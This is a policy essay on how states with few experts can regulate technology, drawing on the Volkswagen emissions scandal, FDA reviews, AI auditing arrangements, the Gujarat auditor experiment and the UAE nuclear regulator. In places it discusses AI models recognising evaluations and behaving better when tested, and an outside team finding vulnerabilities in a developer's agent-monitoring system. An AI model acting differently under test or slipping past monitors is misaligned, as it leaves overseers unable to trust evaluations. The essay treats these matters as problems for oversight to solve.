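Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Before a carmaker could sell a new model in the EU, it needed approval from one national authority, which relied largely on a private testing company to run or witness the emissions tests. The carmaker paid the testing company and could choose which country to apply in, because approval from one member state was valid in all of them. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds.

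Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this pattern from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but the software weakened them on the road.

The same trick deceived American regulators. Carmakers ran most of the certification tests there too, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) could check the results in their own laboratories. Their standard tests missed the cheating because the software recognised those tests as well, and the EPA certified Volkswagen's diesels for model years 2009 to 2015.

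Outside researchers found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in CARB's laboratory. The research group had expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. Nobody involved was looking for fraud, and the study cost less than $100,000.

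The regulators' own engineers were then decisive. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. An agency without a laboratory might have closed the case, but CARB tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. When it changed the laboratory test to run one part of the usual driving pattern repeatedly, emissions rose as the test went on. CARB and the EPA refused to certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen could explain this, and in September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

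European officials had similar evidence earlier. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, reported in 2011 that diesel cars it had measured on the road emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. EU law had banned software of this kind since 2007, yet a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no national authority had looked for it before the scandal. The inquiry attributed the slow introduction of road tests partly to political priorities, such as sparing carmakers new burdens after the 2008 financial crisis.

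A lack of experts therefore explains little of the European failure. The Joint Research Centre had the skills and the data but could not withdraw an approval, and the national authorities that could did not follow up. Weak incentives probably contributed, because a strict testing company or authority could lose business to a more lenient one elsewhere. The scandal alone cannot show how much carmakers' payments for testing and approval mattered compared with governments' wish to protect their car industries.

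It may also have been easier for American officials to pursue a German company. That cannot be the full explanation, because in 1998 the EPA settled for about $1 billion with makers of truck engines, including the American companies Caterpillar and Cummins, over similar software. That earlier case makes it more embarrassing that the agency missed Volkswagen's software for six years. The EPA knew how to test vehicles on the road but had concentrated on heavy trucks.

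The EU has since added road tests. Since September 2020, the Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 ($35,000) for each car that breaks the rules.

### The FDA's second analysis

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to give the FDA data on each patient in its main trials. The agency's statisticians rerun the company's analysis and then vary its assumptions, for example about what happened to patients who dropped out. Physicians read the records of people who died or had serious side effects. Inspectors visit some of the clinics to check that the patients' files match the data. Many other medicines regulators rely mostly on the company's own analysis.

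This work can lead to very different conclusions from those in the published research. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's verdicts on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published about them. FDA reviewers had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% seemed positive to a reader of the journals, because many of the other trials were unpublished or presented more favorably.

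The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA became so influential because its reputation for competence among doctors, scientists and politicians protected it from companies that wanted faster or easier approvals. The best-known episode began in 1960, when Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, kept asking for better evidence on the sedative thalidomide despite pressure from the manufacturer. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which gave reviewers more to examine and more authority to reject drugs.

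Carpenter also emphasises that the agency is a gatekeeper. A company earns nothing from a drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to answer reviewers' questions. It also designs its trials with their likely objections in mind. In-house experts can therefore improve even evidence that they never check.

In-house experts cannot force their own managers to listen. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its statistical reviewer had found the evidence insufficient. None of the 11 outside advisers had accepted the main trial as proof that the drug worked. The manufacturer gave it up in 2024. As with the 787's lightning protection, the regulator had the expertise, but someone senior decided against it. The FDA did at least publish the statistician's review, so outsiders could see the disagreement and judge the reasons for it.

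### Industry fees and the staff cuts of 2025

Companies pay for much of this work. Reviews had become so slow by 1992 that Congress let the FDA charge fees for them. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for most reviews. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its human drugs programme.

Von Knebel writes that the fees have led to faster approvals but also more safety withdrawals. The faster approvals are well established, but the link to withdrawals is disputed, and deadlines may matter more than who pays. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews became faster when the FDA had more staff, whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. In a 2012 study, they found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems. The FDA had challenged the data in an earlier version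 of this work, and the researchers had to correct some of it, but the pattern remained.

One possible reason is that reviewers rush to finish. Another is that difficult applications take longest and would have caused more problems anyway. The researchers favoured the first explanation, but their data could not completely rule out the second.

Faster reviews also save lives, because patients get good drugs sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate depends on many assumptions, including how much patients gained from the average new drug, but it is a good reason not to treat every deadline as a concession to industry.

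The fees did not protect the FDA from job cuts. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, while promising to spare drug reviewers and inspectors. Many of those who lost their jobs had supported the reviewers, for instance by arranging meetings and inspections. That June, the FDA told the drug company KalVista that it would miss the deadline for deciding on the company's drug because of heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug a few weeks later. The centre that reviews most medicines also had five heads in 2025, some of them temporary.

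It is too early to judge the effect on safety. The FDA approved nearly as many new drugs in 2025 as in 2024, but that is weak evidence of the quality of its reviews, since dangerous side effects can take years to emerge. In 2025 the agency also began offering selected companies reviews in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. If Carpenter's findings about deadlines still hold, the greatest risk is the combination of fewer staff and less time.

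### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator should decide for itself which changes are significant. When a vendor calls an update minor, officials can send the old and new versions the same few hundred cases and compare the answers. The triage ministry could do this without seeing the model's weights, as long as it kept the cases secret. A large difference would give the ministry's specialists something to examine, which is the step the FAA missed with MCAS, though it would not prove the update was dangerous.

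The ministry could also ask for the vendor's raw results, as the FDA does. A vendor that reports a 3% error rate must have a record of each test case, the app's answer and the score. With these records, two clinicians and a statistician could rescore the answers and see which cases the vendor left out. They would still depend on the vendor for the records, so they should repeat some of the tests themselves.

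Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading AI models, like Volkswagen's cars, could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model might then behave better in a test even if nobody had programmed it to. Evaluators can respond as CARB did, by changing the test and comparing the results with behaviour in normal use. This is harder with a chatbot than with a car because the measurement is less certain. Volkswagen's engineers would accept a nitrogen oxides reading from an instrument in the back of a Jetta, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed a model's apparent safety just by letting it answer freely.

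The researchers in West Virginia also didn't need permission, since anyone can rent a car. AI researchers can often buy access to a finished product, but the vendor can close their accounts or forbid certain tests. A state could protect outside researchers who test products in good faith, but it would still need a few staff who could repeat an alarming result and argue with the vendor about it.

The FDA's long reviews would be much harder to copy for AI. A tablet has the same ingredients years after its approval, so a ten-month review stays useful for a long time. If an AI vendor replaces its model every few months, the version under review may be gone before the review ends. Von Knebel observes that traditional regulation assumed fairly stable technologies. Medicines regulators have also had decades to agree on what counts as a successful trial, while AI evaluators have no equally settled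 standard for judging whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack.

Stein and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes public experts more necessary. They compared nine American oversight systems and found that public bodies did more of the checking where risks were uncertain, harm to outsiders was severe and companies' claims were expensive to verify. On this basis, they suggest that regulators in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of employees for AI. But they did not measure whether the systems worked. They also describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aviation oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA leaving 79 of 91 tasks to Boeing while keeping formal responsibility for the decision.

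The FDA, the FAA and the EPA could also keep companies from selling in a very large market by withholding approval, a power most AI regulators lack. Volkswagen gave CARB's engineers their answer when it needed approval for the next year's cars. A health ministry should therefore ask a triage vendor for its raw results before signing the contract.

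## Can outside auditors replace the regulator's own experts?

A health ministry that obtains a triage vendor's raw results still needs people to rescore them. If it has none, it can hire an outside firm, or a law can require the vendor to hire one. The auditors then work for a separate organisation, unlike the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA about their own employer's aircraft. But an audit firm still has a conflict of interest if it hopes to work for the vendor again.

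### The case for private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for private auditing, in which independent companies and non-profits use deep access to non-public information to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and pay security testers to attack their systems, both under strict terms.

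Private auditors can probably also work faster than a government. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. A public body that takes several months to recruit one engineer would struggle to keep up, whereas a private firm can pay market salaries and start work when a model is ready.

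Specialisation is another advantage of outside auditors. A full audit of a frontier developer would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to chatbots, and few teams have experts in all of these. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract. A small state might need a specialist in biological weapons for only two weeks a year, so it has good reason to hire one from a firm that has work for them the rest of the year.

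Having several auditors also disperses power. A single government institute can be wrong, or its minister can pressure it, and nobody else may have the access needed to notice. If four organisations examine the same developers, one bad judgement does less damage. This benefit is smaller for states outside the United States. Most well-known evaluators of frontier models are American or British, and the White House could ask a developer to withhold a model from them as easily as it asked for one to be withheld from AISI.

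The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. A regulator that buys an audit in 2026 should therefore assume that a determined vendor could deceive the auditor.

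Some of the proposal's writers work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products and could gain from more auditing. But the proposal would also restrict auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties. It would impose cooling-off periods on people moving between auditing and industry, and set standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Governments would set up a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

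In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose going further. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars, license private regulators, and require companies to hire one. The private regulators would decide how to reach the outcome and compete to do it better or more cheaply. One that supervises banks might build software that constantly samples the transactions the banks' AI systems handle. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them.

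The scheme is attractive to small states because a private regulator could hold licences in many countries. A government could accept a firm that already works elsewhere, and the firm could spread the cost of its tools across all its markets. The government could also ask for something different, such as better results in its own language, though Hadfield and Clark expect that to cost more.

The government still has to find out whether the private regulator achieved the outcome. For the triage app, it could use hospital admissions, since severe asthma attacks happen every week. Success is much harder to measure for a cyber-attack that a model might enable once in ten years. After nine years without an attack, the government would still have almost no evidence of whether its licensed regulator was good or lucky. It would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, and for that it needs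 people who understand them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to work mainly remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams used their own methods to test early versions of GPT-5 for skills such as offensive hacking and laboratory planning. Such testing can reveal a lot about a model but little about how the company uses it internally. For example, evaluators with remote access could not have seen the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls before the Hugging Face break-in.

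*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

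The second assessment went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff ongoing access. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these terms with those of the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

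| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Audit under the Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | State law |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information, and must describe what kind |
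| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto for Anthropic | Assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for a delay | The developer publishes a summary and the redacted report within 30 days |

The lack of a veto is a real concession, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents it as the main news. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and narrower rights to publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

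Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but METR is less independent. Anthropic can end METR's visit if it dislikes the findings, which a bank in the United States cannot do to its resident examiners because they are public officials. Even if METR takes no fee, it needs the company's goodwill to continue its research, which gives it a reason to be careful about how it words bad news.

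### What METR could and could not publish

METR's first publications under these terms suggest that the risk of timidity can be overstated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, even though Anthropic would presumably have preferred full agreement.

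METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

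Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its own research. But the redactions leave a foreign regulator with a conclusion it can't check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an official in Nairobi or Jakarta has no way to find out whether another competent team would have chosen the same one.

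Two proposals would improve on this without publishing secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators the full report and the public a redacted one. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a senior employee accountable for the company's response. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if unresolved there, eventually to a government body. Neither proposal settles which governments would receive this information. The developer's home government is the obvious candidate, and a state that buys the model from abroad might get only the public version.

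Embedded assessors also answer only some of a regulator's questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest they start with how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits the agents to do and whether its models behave as intended. A small state could hardly investigate any of this itself, so even a redacted report is valuable. But six assessors in San Francisco will not find out whether an app recognises asthma in Kinyarwanda. Hugging Face's policy chief pointed out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is of limited use without the right expertise and tests that others can repeat.

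### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require such checks. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An independent auditor must check each year whether they comply with the law.

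The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the first chamber passed, contains sensible protections. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must describe its methods and conflicts of interest. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

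That last rule is weaker than it seems, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be rehired, and the bill lets the developer choose its auditor. A strict auditor could collect its full fee this year and lose next year's contract. The bill does not require developers to change auditors periodically or the state to license auditors.

The bill also gives the state little opportunity to notice a bad audit. Developers send redacted reports to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The bill doesn't require them to hand over unredacted versions, though it keeps any that the state holds out of public records. The agency could pay for some experts by charging developers for the cost of administering the law, but the bill does not provide for those experts to repeat any of an auditor's work.

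The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but not a fine under this law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

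The audit checks a company mainly against rules that the company wrote, so a developer with a modest framework could pass easily and one with an ambitious framework could fail. Even so, auditing modest promises is better than leaving them unchecked, and a public framework lets outsiders criticise the company for aiming too low.

Most of this is untested. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty a year later. New York passed a similar duty but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The federal government may also try to stop such state laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, as Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* reports. There appears to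 be no similar suit against the Illinois law. If Congress or a federal agency introduces an equivalent audit, the Illinois law would let developers follow that one instead.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether the choice of auditor matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid.

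This system had stricter rules than the one in Illinois. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the readings and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

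The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
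- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the factories under the old system. This let Duflo and colleagues measure how much auditors lied when the factory was their customer. For particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants,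 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The same auditors behaved differently depending on who had hired them. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within each firm still showed higher, more truthful readings under the new one. So most of the improvement can't have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The new system did not end false reporting, since its auditors still placed suspiciously many factories just below the particulate limit.

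The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of factories under the old system. The dirtiest factories improved most. They had good reason to, because Gujarat's regulator punishes serious violations and had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

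The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus also helped.

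The Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy for AI, for three reasons. An AI product may change more in ten days than a boiler's smoke does, so a back-check must use the version that the auditor tested. The engineers in Gujarat had standard instruments and a legal limit, whereas AI evaluators disagree about how to score an answer. And the experiment could draw on more than 30 audit firms a year, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth. Assigning auditors at random makes little difference if only two are qualified and one already works for the developer. The pool of auditors for simpler work, such as testing a triage app, could be much larger.

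### PIP's breast implants

An auditor can also fail without lying. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a type of private certifier, to sell the implants in the EU. National governments authorise these certifiers, and manufacturers choose and pay them. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

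According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that period it did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's founder later told investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

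The PIP case does not prove that the certifier's fee mattered. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, its certifier, and nobody has shown that the certifier knew about the silicone. But a certifier that depends on its customers for income has little reason to make surprise visits or ask for invoices, so the fee may have made TÜV Rheinland less thorough. The rules also required too little of certifiers. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

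Public inspectors did somewhat better, though not consistently. The US FDA inspected the PIP factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how it made its saline implants. The fraud involving its silicone implants continued in Europe for almost another decade. National authorities there had relied on the certificate, and surgeons' complaints reached them long after most of the harm was done.

The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI regulator could ask for something similar, so that a vendor can't switch to a more careful version for the week of the test. The auditor could send its test cases through ordinary patients' accounts and spread them over a month. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits among the options for embedded assessments, but the known agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI don't include them.

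### How often should a regulator check its auditors?

A simple model shows why back-checks work, and why they stop working when the regulator lacks skill. Suppose an auditor gains an amount *G* by writing a false report, mostly through future business. The regulator back-checks a share *p* of all reports. A back-check exposes a false report with probability *d*, and the auditor then pays a penalty *L*. The expected cost of lying is *p* × *d* × *L*, so honesty pays if

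*p* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *G* is £200,000 ($270,000) and *L* is £2 million ($2.7 million). If a back-check has a 50% chance of exposing a false report, *d* is 0.5 and the regulator has to check more than 20% of reports. The match with the share in Gujarat is a coincidence. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality of the back-checks.

| Chance that a back-check exposes a false report (*d*) | Share of reports the regulator must check (*p*) |
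|---|---|
| 80% | More than 12.5% |
| 50% | More than 20% |
| 25% | More than 40% |
| 10% | Checking every report only cancels out the gain |

In the last row, the regulator repeats all of its auditors' work and so pays for it twice, but the auditors still have no net reason to be honest. A ministry therefore can't make up for weak experts just by ordering more checks.

The triage app illustrates what *d* means in practice. Suppose an auditor reports that the app misses 1% of severe asthma attacks, when it actually misses 6%. If the ministry writes 50 new cases and treats three or more misses as a sign of a false report, it would expose the lie about 58% of the time. With 200 cases and a threshold of six misses, that rises to about 98%. In both tests, an honest report of 1% would fail less than 2% of the time.

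As in a test before lifting a suspension, the cases have to resemble those of real patients. If the ministry's staff write only textbook emergencies, the app may pass all 200 and *d* falls almost to zero. The ministry could borrow a clinician from a hospital for a few weeks a year to write more realistic cases, but it also needs a statistician who can set the threshold. Two or three such people are far fewer than a full testing team, but outside auditors can't replace them, because they make the auditors' reports believable.

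The ministry could also test the auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the ministry could take an open-weight model, retrain it to ignore one kind of emergency and give it to the auditor as if it were an ordinary product. An auditor who reports no fault has been careless or dishonest. Because the ministry knows the right answer, it does not have to argue over how the fault was measured. It would need one engineer who can retrain a model. It should use the method sparingly, since auditors who are tested this way often will start to look for planted faults instead of real ones.

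### Honest mistakes, reputation and the choice of auditor

Two competent teams can get different results, as happened in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, so a back-check can wrongly condemn an honest report. The model leaves out this possibility. If a back-check condemns an honest report with probability *f*, an auditor does better by being honest only if *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* is greater than *G*. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the regulator must check more than 25% of reports instead of 20%. If its staff are so unskilled that they condemn honest and false reports equally often, no penalty is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

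Mistaken penalties also drive away good auditors. With those figures, an honest firm would expect to lose £50,000 on every report it signed. A regulator should therefore punish an auditor heavily only on evidence of bad faith, such as results for test cases it never ran, and handle ordinary disagreements by repeating the test. But evidence of bad faith is harder to find than a wrong number, so this fairer rule lowers *d*.

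Concern for reputation can make auditors stricter or more lenient. If customers and governments value accuracy, a public scandal harms an auditor much more than the fine does. This probably applies to METR, which has little to offer apart from its credibility. In Gujarat, factories valued leniency, so a reputation for it was an asset to auditors. A vendor that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law may well want a lenient auditor too.

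The regulator also has to be able to collect the penalty. A small non-profit can't pay £2 million, and a foreign firm may choose not to. Barring the auditor from future work is easier, though awkward if there are only three firms to choose from. At a checking rate of 20%, a small state that receives five audit reports a year would check just one, so it should pick that report at random and tell nobody beforehand. The model doesn't help with an auditor who is honest but incompetent, because *G* is then zero and the report is still wrong.

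These problems all affect the left side of the inequality. The Gujarat reforms also reduced *G*, because a factory could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor. Suppose a state does the same and cuts the gain from a false report from £200,000 to £20,000. It then has to check only slightly more than 2% of reports if *d* is 0.5, and just over 10% if *d* is 0.1. The state would still need some back-checks, because the vendor could bribe the auditor directly.

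A state with few experts should therefore start by taking the choice of auditor away from the vendor. The triage ministry could do this without a new law. It could require the vendor, in the contract, to pay a fixed sum for auditing into an account the ministry controls, and then pick the auditor itself, by lot if several are qualified. This would probably raise the price of the app, because the vendor will pass on the cost. It also requires an honest ministry. If officials want the app to pass because they announced it at a press conference, the auditor will soon learn to give them the result they want.

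## Can a regulator built on foreign staff become independent of them?

A state with too few experts of its own can hire specialists from abroad as staff instead of leaving the checking to private auditors. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did this for nuclear power. In 2009 it founded the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) to oversee its first nuclear plant, at Barakah on the Gulf coast. A group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) built the plant's four reactors, and few Emiratis had any experience inspecting one.

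FANR is probably the best example of a newcomer overseeing complicated foreign technology. Its staff is now mostly Emirati, and it made a finished reactor wait almost two years for a licence. It is harder to tell whether FANR could judge the safety of a new reactor without foreign help.

### Foreign staff, consultants and Korean reviews

FANR's first director general was William Travers, a former senior official at the US nuclear regulator. FANR filled most senior posts with people from countries that had regulated reactors for decades, and recruited young Emiratis for them to train. In December 2011, when it had 128 employees, 13 senior regulators from 12 countries reviewed its work at the government's invitation. The reviewers thought FANR had roughly enough people, but they noted many vacancies and called the high proportion of expatriates "a vulnerability" (International Atomic Energy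 Agency, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates*, 2011).

FANR's nuclear safety department had only 27 people, too few to do all the work of reviewing the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation's (ENEC) application to build the first reactors. Three groups of consultants therefore did half of the review, about 18 person-years of work. FANR's senior staff assessed the consultants' work and took responsibility for the final safety reports. The IAEA team accepted this on condition that FANR remained an "intelligent customer", a buyer who knows enough to judge the advice it pays for. But many of the people at FANR who had that knowledge were also foreigners.

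FANR also used safety reviews from the supplier's country. The Barakah reactors follow the design of two South Korean ones, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) had already reviewed. In May 2010 FANR signed an agreement with KINS on sharing information, training staff and giving advice. FANR could then draw on the Korean findings where the designs matched and concentrate on the differences, such as the Gulf's warmer seawater. The Korean design also helped FANR write its regulations quickly, because Korean rules resemble the American ones it was using as a model.

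A state that relies on another country's review may also inherit its mistakes. In 2013 South Korean authorities discovered forged test results for safety cables at several reactors, including the two that Barakah was modelled on. FANR then inspected Barakah and suppliers' factories for counterfeit parts and had found none by 2016, according to the journalist Corrina Thomson's summary of a FANR presentation that year. An inspector can check whether a cable matches its certificate without reanalysing the whole reactor design.

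### The citizens' share of FANR's staff

FANR has published staff figures fairly regularly. The table combines figures from Thomson's article, Emirates 24|7, Khaleej Times' *Young Emirati experts ensure future of nuclear energy sector* (2022) and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). Except for 2016, the numbers of Emiratis and foreigners are calculated from the percentages.

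| Year | All staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 202 | 62% | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | About 159 | About 82 |
| 2022 | More than 250 | 72% | About 180 | About 70 |
| 2026 | 245 | 79% | About 194 | About 51 |

The number of foreign staff at FANR rose slightly between 2016 and 2018, even though their share fell. While FANR was reviewing the first reactor's licence, it added Emiratis without cutting the people who could train them. The number of foreign staff then fell by more than a third over the next eight years.

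The share of Emiratis among all staff can differ from their share in technical jobs. In 2016, foreigners made up 43% of FANR's operations division but only 17% of its administration. By 2026, however, 78% of its nuclear inspectors were Emirati, almost the same as the share of all staff, so FANR had not reached its overall share by filling administrative jobs with Emiratis.

Emiratis always held the formal power at FANR, because the law requires every board member to be a qualified citizen and the board grants, suspends and revokes licences. But foreigners ran FANR from day to day until June 2026, when the UAE's president appointed Hamad Al Kaabi as director general. According to *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as Director General* (Al Amir, 2026), he had been the board's deputy chairman since 2009 and had represented the UAE at the IAEA. He knows the nuclear programme thoroughly, but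 someone who has spent 17 years building it may find it harder to shut a reactor down.

### Evidence of competence

FANR had qualified more than 90 inspectors by 2026, but that is a running total that may include people who have left, and a headcount is a poor measure of what inspectors can do. FANR's training programme is better evidence of their skills. Graduates learn the basics of nuclear engineering and regulation, and some employees have studied at KINS or at universities in the UAE, Britain and South Korea. FANR and Nawah, the company that operates the Barakah plant, also ran a 25-week course on the plant's systems, which eight FANR employees finished in 2022. Inspectors could hardly learn the details of the plant anywhere else, but they may also pick up the operator's ideas about what can go wrong.

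FANR also had to keep the people it trained. Under an early scholarship scheme, 166 students promised to work for either FANR or ENEC for five years after graduating. The two employers offered comparable terms, so ENEC could not outbid the regulator. The IAEA praised this arrangement. In 2022 Christer Viktorsson, then FANR's director general, told Khaleej Times that nuclear experts were very valuable because FANR could not easily hire them from outside.

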